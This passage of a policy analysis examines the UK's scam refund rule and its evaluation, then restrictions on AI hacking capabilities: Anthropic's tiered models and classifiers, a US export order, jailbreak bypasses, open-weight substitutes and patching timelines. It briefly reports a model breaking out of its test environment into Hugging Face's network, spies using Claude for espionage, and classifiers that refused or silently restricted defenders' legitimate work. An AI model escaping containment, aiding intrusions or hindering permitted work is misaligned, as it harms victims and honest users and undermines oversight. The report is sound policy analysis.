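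The networks could have covered more of the problem while keeping their rule simple. Mastercard, American Express and Discover partly did this by applying the shift to lost and stolen cards as well, and by treating a chip card with a PIN as safer than one without, but Visa did not. Hayashi's figures combine Visa with Mastercard and Discover, so they can't show whether the broader rule led to less fraud.

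## What happened when UK banks had to refund scam victims

A British rule that took effect on 7 October 2024 requires banks and other payment firms to refund victims of APP scams, but lets the firms decide how to prevent the scams. The American chip rule specified what equipment shops should install, so the British rule is a more direct test of the theory that a party facing a loss will look for the cheapest way to avoid it.

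### From a voluntary code to a compulsory rule

From May 2019, many large banks followed a voluntary code under which they refunded tricked customers unless an exception applied, such as when the customer had ignored a warning. By 2022 the code covered around 90% of relevant payments. In 2023, members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms refunded 17%, or 48% including TSB, which guaranteed refunds without joining the code. The cost generally fell on the firm that sent the money, while the firm that held the scammer's account paid nothing.

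The Payment Systems Regulator, the British agency that oversees payment networks, replaced the code with a compulsory rule for Faster Payments, a network for near-instant transfers between British accounts. The Bank of England adopted similar terms for CHAPS, a network for large payments. If the retired teacher reports her £6,000 loss, her bank has two hours to notify the receiving firm and normally five business days to refund her. It then collects half the refund, £3,000, from the receiving firm. The bank can pause the five-day deadline to investigate, but must decide by the 35th business day.

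The rule has several limits and exceptions:

- The sending firm may deduct up to £100 from a refund and need not pay more than £85,000 per claim.
- It may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, reporting late, withholding information or refusing to involve the police. Neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself.
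- Only individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim.
- Payments abroad, to crypto exchanges, to another account the customer controls, or between two accounts at the same firm are outside the rule. So are ordinary disputes about goods and services.

This rule is close to strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, except that customers do not lose their refunds for ordinary carelessness. Every receiving firm went from paying nothing to paying half of each refund. Firms outside the old code also had to start contributing to refunds for scam payments their customers sent. Code members had been covering nearly all of each refund for their own customers' payments, and their share fell to half, so in theory they had less reason than before to stop such payments.

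### How the evaluators measured the effect

The regulator commissioned the *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which published it in July 2026. The evaluation draws on compulsory data requests to 23 firms covering 95% of Faster Payments, and on 25 interviews with payment firms, trade bodies, consumer groups and others.

The rule applied to all firms at once, so the evaluators had no control group. They compared April to December 2023 with the first 12 months of the rule. They treated the months in between as a transition because the regulator had published the final rule in December 2023 and firms were already preparing for it. To judge whether the rule itself reduced scams, they had to check each step separately: whether the rule changed what a firm stood to lose, whether the firms with most to lose did more to prevent scams, and whether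 scams fell most at those firms.

They dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Otherwise, recent months would have looked better because some victims had not yet come forward. In the 2023 period, this window captured 80% of the losses eventually reported. They used a regression to adjust for the summer peak in scams.

### What the firms built

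Twenty of the 23 firms had expanded their own systems for monitoring outgoing payments and profiling customers since April 2023, and about 15 had changed their warnings. Many had stopped using a fixed threshold, such as warning about every large payment, and instead tailored warnings to the customer and the type of scam. Some had set up teams to call customers and talk them out of a payment.

Receiving firms concentrated on mule accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money and pass it on. They built models to spot suspicious applicants before opening an account, watched incoming payments more closely, and traced and froze linked accounts. Only the receiving firm can see most of these warning signs, as in the teacher's case.

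The firms whose liability had risen most made the largest changes. Six of the 12 firms outside the code introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 in the members' group, which included TSB. One firm outside the code had expected the rule to raise its losses from a relatively small amount to £15 million or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm built new detection models, a way to hold and release suspicious payments, better monitoring of incoming money and clearer payee name checks. Its losses were about half the forecast, although the forecast may have been too high.

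A large code member told Frontier Economics that it had already planned its new controls on outgoing payments. But having to pay half the refunds on incoming payments gave its fraud team "more ammunition from a business case perspective", and it installed a new system for detecting mule accounts. Other members said the rule had sped up work they had already planned. Members and non-members introduced similar numbers of significant new measures, about seven and eight per firm respectively. The evaluators based these counts on firms' own descriptions and call them illustrative, so the interviews are the better evidence.

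Some of the new measures would also help against AI-assisted scams. One member added new detection rules and an app display showing whether the bank was really on the phone, and reports of scammers impersonating the bank fell by more than 70%. A cloned voice does not get around the display, because the customer checks the app instead of judging the caller. The display would not have helped the teacher, whose caller claimed to be her grandson.

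Publicity influenced banks much less than liability did. In October 2023, the regulator began publishing the largest banking groups' fraud and refund figures, hoping that embarrassment and lost customers would push them to improve. Most interviewees mentioned the figures only when prompted, and firms used them mainly to compare themselves with competitors. The evaluators found no clear sign that badly ranked banks lost more customers.

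### Lower losses and more refunds

Losses to scams over Faster Payments fell by an average of £6.1 million a month (£73 million a year), or about 21%. Moving the start of the transition three months earlier or later puts the fall between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month. People were also sending more money through the network, so losses fell further as a share of payments, from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

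The number of scam payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but climbed to 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams, in which the victim pays a fairly small sum for goods that never arrive. Some firms also reported that scammers now asked for several small payments to avoid triggering fraud alerts.

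Firms refunded 65% of losses after the rule, up from 54%. The rate rose from 64% to 73% among code members and from 16% to 35% among other firms. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms keep records differently and their customers suffer different kinds of scam. Firms also judge similar cases differently. One firm outside the code rejected 28% of claims by value because it thought the customers had not been careful enough, while most larger firms rejected hardly any for that reason.

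### Why the banks' own figures went up

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that APP scam losses rose by 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. Frontier Economics attributes the difference mainly to timing, because UK Finance counts a loss when a firm closes the claim, while the evaluators count it when the victim pays. If a man put money into a fake investment scheme in June 2023, realised it was a scam in December 2024 and had his claim settled in January 2025, UK Finance would add his loss to 2025, although he paid more than a year before the rule began. Data from one claims company suggest that victims of investment scams take 18 months on average to report them.

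As a check, the evaluators regrouped their own data by the date of the claim. On that basis, claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, close to the 21% rise in UK Finance's figures without investment scams. The two sets of data therefore agree, but slow reporting of investment scams is only part of the explanation, because it can't account for a rise in figures that exclude them. Romance scams, which also take time to come to light, may explain some of that rise. Scams may also have begun to increase again during 2025, as the number of payments did, and a 12-month average would partly hide this.

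Later data do not settle the question. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rule began, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed about 58,400 refundable claims, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. These figures are based on when claims were closed, so they may include scams that happened much earlier.

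Over the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money in refundable claims. The 88% figure is higher than the evaluators' 65% because it excludes claims that firms rejected entirely. It is a good measure of whether firms pay the claims they accept, but not of how likely victims are to get their money back.

### Other explanations for the fall

The best evidence that the rule reduced scams is that the firms with the highest scam rates made the largest cuts. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to all the money they received, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. For payments that customers sent, the five firms with the highest scam rates cut them by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest rates ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase.

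Part of this pattern would probably have appeared without the refund requirement. A firm with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to improve by chance, and firms with immature controls had easier improvements to make. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises these firms, was also pressing them over mule accounts and fraud controls. Code members had generally received less scam money than other firms even when receiving it cost them nothing, so liability is not the only reason firms act. But all five of the worst receiving firms made cuts of more than half, which is too much to attribute to chance alone, and several firms outside the code said they based investment decisions on expected refunds.

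Two other policies changed at about the same time. The regulator extended payee name checks to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024, but the largest banks had introduced them from 2020 and already covered about 90% of payments, so the extension can explain only a little of the fall. A law that took effect on 30 October 2024 gave firms more time to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent, just when the refund rule gave them more reason to do so. The law and the refund rule may well have worked together, so their effects are harder to separate.

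Losses might also have risen without the rule, as more people paid online and criminals made more use of AI. In that case, the comparison with 2023 understates the rule's effect. Frontier Economics therefore concludes that the rule was a key driver of the fall, but does not estimate how much of the fall it caused. When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the results, however, it attributed the whole £73 million to the policy.

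### Scams that moved outside the rule

Some scammers seem to have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on scam payments to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing suggests that the rule pushed some scams to foreign accounts, and most interviewees believed that at least some had moved. If the rule caused all of the £39 million increase, it would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction in domestic losses.

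The evidence on crypto is weaker. Losses on scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, according to an estimate scaled up from 13 firms. But they were already growing before the regulator finalised the rule, grew fastest while firms were preparing for it, and have fallen slightly since it took effect. Growth in crypto probably explains part of the increase. Many firms also include these payments in their ordinary scam figures, so adding the whole increase to the international losses would count some of it twice.

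The rule also leaves out scams between two accounts at the same firm. These rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though most were small. Total losses from fraud that customers did not authorise, such as the use of stolen card details, hardly changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025.

Firms' priorities may also have affected other kinds of fraud. Many said their new monitoring helped against these too, but some, particularly smaller firms, had moved staff and money from other controls to focus on losses they would have to refund.

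### The costs and the net benefit

The policies cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. About £31 million to £41 million of this went on prevention, and the rest on handling claims, settling disputes with other firms, and reporting. These figures are rough because they come from 17 firms' own estimates. Where a firm could not say how much of a cost was due to the policies, the evaluators assumed 50% for the low estimate and 80% for the high one.

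| £ million a year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −56 | −44 |
| **Net benefit from measured effects** | **17** | **29** |
| Likely fall in scams not yet reported | 18 | 18 |
| Growth in international scams | −39 | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both additions** | **−4** | **8** |

The £18 million figure is based on the assumption that scams with long reporting delays fell as much as the others. The £39 million figure is based on the deliberately harsh assumption that the rule caused all the growth in international scams.

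The table excludes refunds because they move losses from victims to firms without reducing them. Refunds still matter to victims, who gained £39 million a year from higher refund rates and another £34 million from avoiding losses that nobody would have refunded. Firms' total refund bill did not change because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss.

Frontier Economics believes the true net benefit is probably positive, because scams would otherwise have grown. But its calculation also omits the cost of delaying legitimate payments, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that cost from the calculated net benefit gives a range from minus £29 million to plus £2 million. However, Frontier also puts no value on the distress that victims were spared. The evaluators estimate 34,800 fewer scams a year, and in a survey only 15% of victims reported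 no long-term effects. If sparing someone that experience is worth even £500, the benefit rises by £17 million.

On first-year figures, the rule roughly breaks even as a way of reducing total costs. The case for it is stronger for those who, like Calabresi and Melamed, also care about who bears the loss, because the rule moved a large sum from individuals to firms.

### Careless customers and false claims

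Some people had predicted that guaranteed refunds would create moral hazard by making customers less careful. The evaluators found no evidence that this had happened, but most of the available tests are weak.

Firms have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026. These figures are a poor measure of ordinary carelessness, because a firm has to prove gross negligence. Several firms consider that standard almost impossible to meet. Those that do use it most often reject customers for failing to answer questions about the claim, which has nothing to do with how carefully they paid. The share of repeat claims is a somewhat better measure. It has been rising, but the rise began before the refund rule and did not speed up afterwards.

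Low awareness is a more convincing reason to doubt that the rule made people careless. In January 2025, only 24% of 1,509 people surveyed knew about the rule, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they don't know about. This reason may weaken over time, though. In the same survey, 53% of victims who had received a refund were confident of getting their money back after a future scam, compared with 30% of victims who had not and 25% of people who had never been scammed.

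Moral hazard would most likely appear in small online purchases. One firm complained that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer has any reason to check the seller. Purchase-scam payments have risen by over 10% since the rule took effect. Customers may be taking less care, as the firm's complaint implies, or scammers may have shifted towards payments too small to trigger an alarm. A better test would compare customers whose firms deduct £100 from refunds with those whose firms do not, since the deduction can wipe out the refund on a cheap purchase.

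Customers can also make false claims. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false, but they admit that a customer's first false claim is hard to detect in the time allowed. In data from 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it, although their value rose only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The entire increase came from medium-sized and large firms outside the old code, where refunds had previously been rare. False claims are therefore a problem for some firms, but so far a small one compared with the £73 million reduction in losses. American banks had a similar experience when they began refunding disputed cash withdrawals.

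### Refunding scams or preventing them

Some critics see the rule as a refund system more than a way of preventing scams. Firms complained that it made them "underwrite" risks they could not fully control, such as large investment scams that were hard to detect when the customer paid. Others objected that only payment firms have to pay, although most scams begin on online platforms or with calls and texts.

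For some scams, the critics are right that the rule compensates victims but does little to stop scammers. One firm described prevention as "almost non-existent" for small one-off purchases, because an alert on every such payment would overwhelm its staff and annoy honest customers. Victims of romance and investment scams sometimes insist on paying even after hours on the phone with the bank's fraud team. Once the money has gone, receiving firms return only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

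The rule still appears to prevent some scams. Firms spent more of their extra money on prevention than on processing claims, and the receiving firms with the worst records cut fraud sharply once scams began to cost them money. The criticism is a better argument for making other companies pay too than for letting the receiving firms stop.

The burden on payment firms is also uneven. At most of them, annual refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at three they rose by more than 1%, including one where they rose by 2.6%. The regulator said there was no evidence of firms leaving the market, but Frontier Economics reports that the financial technology company Tred left at the start of 2025 and named the rule as a key reason. The regulator planned to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

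## Whether restrictions on AI models hold, and what they cost defenders

Some scammers seem to have responded to the British refund rule by switching to payments it does not cover. Attackers turned away by one AI provider can likewise try another model, so a restriction helps only while the alternatives are worse or harder to get. Restrictions also get in the way of honest users. Both effects became easier to see in 2026, after Anthropic built a model whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous for the public.

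### One model in two versions

In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of companies that defend networks or maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which has classifiers covering cyber-security, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, while the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

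Anthropic reported encouraging test results for the classifiers. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, although the testers did not try to evade them. An outside partner made single requests for help with attacks and also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, but got nothing harmful. Outsiders competing for a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

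Anthropic wanted its safeguards to make serious jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it could catch the people using them, and it never claimed that the safeguards were unbreakable. It therefore began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### The June export control

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular leading AI model on national-security grounds. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone that day.

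The government gave few public reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter did not specify the security concern. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies warned the Commerce Department that users could bypass the safeguards. Amazon's researchers had reported one bypass.

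Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing that other public models didn't already offer. It later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over bypasses this minor, no leading provider could release anything. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set by law and based on technical facts.

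On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations (reportedly about 100) that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases.

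The episode supports one argument for restricting models, that a government can act quickly against a single company. The government needed only one letter to have a model withdrawn worldwide within hours, but it could not have repaired the world's software that way. Officials also had some reason to stop and investigate when they heard of a bypass three days after the launch, since they could not yet know how narrow it was.

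But the order was very poorly targeted. A shutdown blocks all legitimate use along with all misuse, so its targetedness ratio, in Anderljung and Hazell's terms, is 1, and it is worthwhile only if the model does more harm than good overall. Vetted American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and foreign ones for longer, though Anthropic's older models stayed online. Greenberg Traurig points out that many business customers had built the models into their own software, so they had to find every internal tool that used one and work out which foreign employees could access it. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have obtained the reported results elsewhere.

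Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how far they take users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion, at least by Anthropic's account. Such a scale could give officials options between doing nothing and shutting down a model, but only if someone other than the provider does the scoring.

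### What the classifiers cost defenders

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the classifiers rerouted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to the less capable Opus 4.8. This figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. If 3% of sessions were security work and the classifiers rerouted them all, the average would be only 3%, yet security teams could not use the better model for any of that work. The figure also includes sessions rerouted for biology, chemistry and suspected copying, so it can't show how often defenders were affected.

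It also predates the stricter classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the July version flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say in its announcement how much more often. These false flags matter because debugging is a large part of a software maker's work. Anthropic had already conceded in June that many users found the safeguards too broad, and Understanding AI judged them almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

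Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran into this problem when its network was breached in July. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how an AI model under test broke out of its test environment and into another organisation's live network. The model was one of OpenAI's, and the network was Hugging Face's. The leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Investigating an intrusion involves examining malicious commands and code, which a classifier can easily mistake for preparing an attack. Hugging Face knows open-weight models better than almost anyone, but the wholesaler of plumbing parts would have struggled to find and run a substitute in the middle of an attack.

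Rerouting a request to another model hinders defenders less than refusing it, and for a while it left them reasonably well placed. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 less capable in cyber-security than Opus 4.8. An honest user whom Fable 5 rerouted to Opus 4.8 in June therefore still had a better model than an attacker relying on GLM-5.2, provided that Opus 4.8 did not refuse the request.

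Users also need to know when a restriction has affected their answer. Fable 5 always notified users when it rerouted a cyber request, but at first it gave people developing advanced AI models worse help without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic made these limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A silent limit would be especially harmful in security work, because an engineer who asked a model to check a program and received no warnings couldn't tell whether the code was sound or the model's help had been restricted.

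Providers can reduce false alarms. In August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had retrained the classifier to allow more of them. This is harder in cyber-security, because an honest engineer and an attacker may need the same answer.

### Who gets the less restricted models

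Tiered access is meant to solve that problem by checking the user. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but they select users differently. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber takes applications and offers several levels of access. Anthropic began with chosen partners and only promised a scheme to which security organisations could apply. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cyber-security and the life sciences. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

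Both schemes favour organisations that can easily prove who they are and why they need access, such as large banks and well-known security firms. A freelance tester or a company with no security staff may find this as hard as the volunteer with no institution to vouch for him does. Nationality can matter too. When the government began to relent in June, it approved American organisations first, so a hospital in Manchester would have had to wait, although criminals could attack it just as easily.

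Organisations outside such a programme still benefit when a partner repairs widely used software, but nobody in the programme is likely to examine the wholesaler's own badly configured server. Verification also takes time, so an organisation that applies only after an intruder gets in may receive an answer too late. Companies that respond to incidents for others would benefit from registering in advance.

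Z.ai has tried to win over some of the people left out. In August it launched a programme that lets volunteer maintainers of open-source software have one of its models scan their code for flaws.

### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a closed model stops delaying attackers once they can download an equally good model. Estimates of how long that takes range from two to ten months, partly because they measure different things.

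AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, on short tasks that each require a particular skill, and found it comparable to the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models. Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October, Barry reported a similar gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated in December that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in general ability.

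| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months at release |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months at release |
| CAISI | Cyber-security | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months at release |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months at release |
| Barry | Cyber-security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in October |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

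Part of the difference between the last two estimates comes from the end date used to measure the gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The gap is six to seven months if measured to October, but about four to six if measured to late August, when Z.ai planned to publish the weights. Raschka's figure likewise grew from 64 to 93 days only because a month passed without a better open-weight model.

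The two estimates also concern different models. Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Moonshot had deliberately weakened that model's hacking skills. The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Epoch AI warns that some of its cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

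Open-weight models can lag closed models less in cyber-security than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February, while its general ability matched that of one from the previous December.

Restrictions on the hardest attacks may last longer than the headline gap between open and closed models suggests, though restrictions on routine attacks may already have stopped working. TechInformed reports a test in which models had to take control of a program through flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model from July, succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, succeeded on 20 on average. Kimi K3 still had a better overall score on that benchmark than GLM-5.2, so an overall score can be a poor guide to how well a model carries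 out the most dangerous attacks.

Mythos Preview is the best example of a capability that a provider withheld from the start. Epoch AI scores it at 165, so GLM-5.3 was still five points behind six months later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 to have caught up. The scores are too uncertain to settle so small a difference, but either way the restriction delayed wider access to the capability by months, as Toner's adaptation buffer assumes.

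Switching to an open-weight model doesn't cost attackers more, either. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but a gang can afford many attempts at that price.

### Limits on open-weight models

Publishing weights ends a developer's control over access, but some Chinese developers have tried to reduce the risk before release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks for more security checks. KrASIA reports that only selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive cyber functions during that time. Two weeks gives defenders some time to prepare, but it is short even for a well-run company that only has to install patches.

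Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was learning how to exploit flaws from the general programming data and security exercises in its training, so the company removed security-related material from both. In the company's test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of a set of exploit tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version. This limit also weakens the model for defenders. Unlike a filter, it remains in place after someone downloads the model, though somebody with suitable data could presumably train the missing skill back in.

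Maier notes that the reduction is small, and outsiders can't check Moonshot's internal test. The score is still high, which also shows how quickly a gap on hard tasks might close. These tasks were probably easier than the V8 ones, because they included a hint and involved flaws that were already public, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. Any such rule would most affect American developers such as Amazon. In December, Amazon's Ergo model was about six months behind the best closed models, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

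### Where blocked attackers go

The evidence that attackers could switch models is strong. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Hugging Face switched models for a legitimate purpose after closed models refused its requests, and a criminal with similar skills could do the same.

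It is harder to know how many attackers do switch to downloaded models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its own model, Claude, to carry out almost all of an espionage campaign. They evidently preferred a closed model, even though its provider was monitoring it and they could have downloaded another model. But known cases are a biased sample, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can find criminals among their own customers, while a gang running a downloaded model leaves no records with any provider.

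After banning an account, a provider may not know whether its owner gave up, opened another account, moved to a competitor or downloaded a model. To measure how often bans displace attackers rather than stop them, investigators would have to recognise the same attackers later by their servers or habits and identify the models they now use. Providers could help by sharing details of those servers and habits with each other when they close an account.

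In the earlier worked example, d was the share of blocked scammers who succeed with another model. For cyber-attacks, d depends on how many blocked attackers switch and how well the substitute works. Suppose 80% switch and the substitute succeeds 90% as often as the blocked model would have. Then d is 0.72, and the example's total cost is about 22.5, more than the 20 from doing nothing. If the substitute can't do the task at all, d is 0 however many attackers switch, and the total cost is 11, slightly less than with the bank's control. Routine hacking now looks more like the first case, but the hardest exploits looked like the second in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 failed all 41 V8 tasks.

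The security newsletter Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep these capabilities from criminals. This was premature for the hardest attacks. Lambert questions whether the withheld capability would have done as much damage as people feared. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he wrote that little seemed to have changed. Disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then surged, in what some called "Black October", and there were reports of more hacks. By the end of the month he still largely held his view but was "nervous about it". The disclosures don't settle whether he is right, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and nobody may have exploited the flaws that were published.

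Since d rises as open-weight models improve, a restriction that is worthwhile in April may do more harm than good by December, when it still inconveniences honest users but hardly delays attackers. Providers should therefore relax a block once freely available models can do what it blocks. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks applies the same idea by giving a jailbreak a low score on the first criterion if weaker models can already do as much. Yet in July, to satisfy the government, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks behaviour weaker models could already reproduce in the company's own tests.

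## Whether targets can be hardened in the time available

Barry estimated in October that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. If that is right, withholding a dangerous skill gives defenders about that long to prepare. Defenders had their first real chance to use such a head start in 2026.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

To fix a flaw in a program, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real, report it to the program's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In six months the company's models flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software,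 but people had time to check only about 6,000. At that pace, checking the others would take nearly two years.

Developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. The true figure is probably higher, because the average covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. By the time of the update, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

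Installing patches adds further weeks. By convention, people who find a flaw publish its details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Attackers can skip most of these steps. They have nobody to notify, and they don't mind if an exploit crashes some of the target machines. If reports passed on by Singapore's cyber-security agency are right, attackers using the newest models may need only hours to find a flaw and write an exploit. A published patch also helps them, because comparing the old code with the new shows what changed. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*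 (2026).

Suppose the maker of the wholesaler's remote-access program takes 7 days to verify a flaw and 14 to write the fix, and the wholesaler takes 30 days to install it, for a total of 51 days. If an attacker studies the patch and has a working exploit one day after its release, the wholesaler is exposed for 29 days. Halving the installation time would cut the exposure to 14 days, but halving the time to write the fix would not shorten it. If the attacker instead finds the flaw on day 10, before the patch exists, the wholesaler is exposed for 41 days, and each day saved in writing the fix reduces the exposure as much as a day saved in installing it.

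### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, began on 7 April with about 50 partners. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Most of the power and water companies in the programme therefore had about two months less than the first partners to prepare.

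By 22 May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model's help two versions before.

Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of the project, explains that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without reporting it to Anthropic's public tally. There are indirect signs of a lot of repair work. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft's July update fixed 570 flaws, 61 of them critical, according to *Patch Tuesday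 July 2026* (Bicer, 2026), a digest from a company that sells patching software. In early November, Richard Horne of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched over a thousand flaws in a month, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Not all of this work is due to Glasswing, because many companies outside it now search their code with AI as well.

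### What volunteers could fix in seven months

Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is a separate and much better documented effort. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May count with an open-source security mailing list in a message titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the count on 2 November.

| Open-source scan | 22 May | 2 November |
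|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
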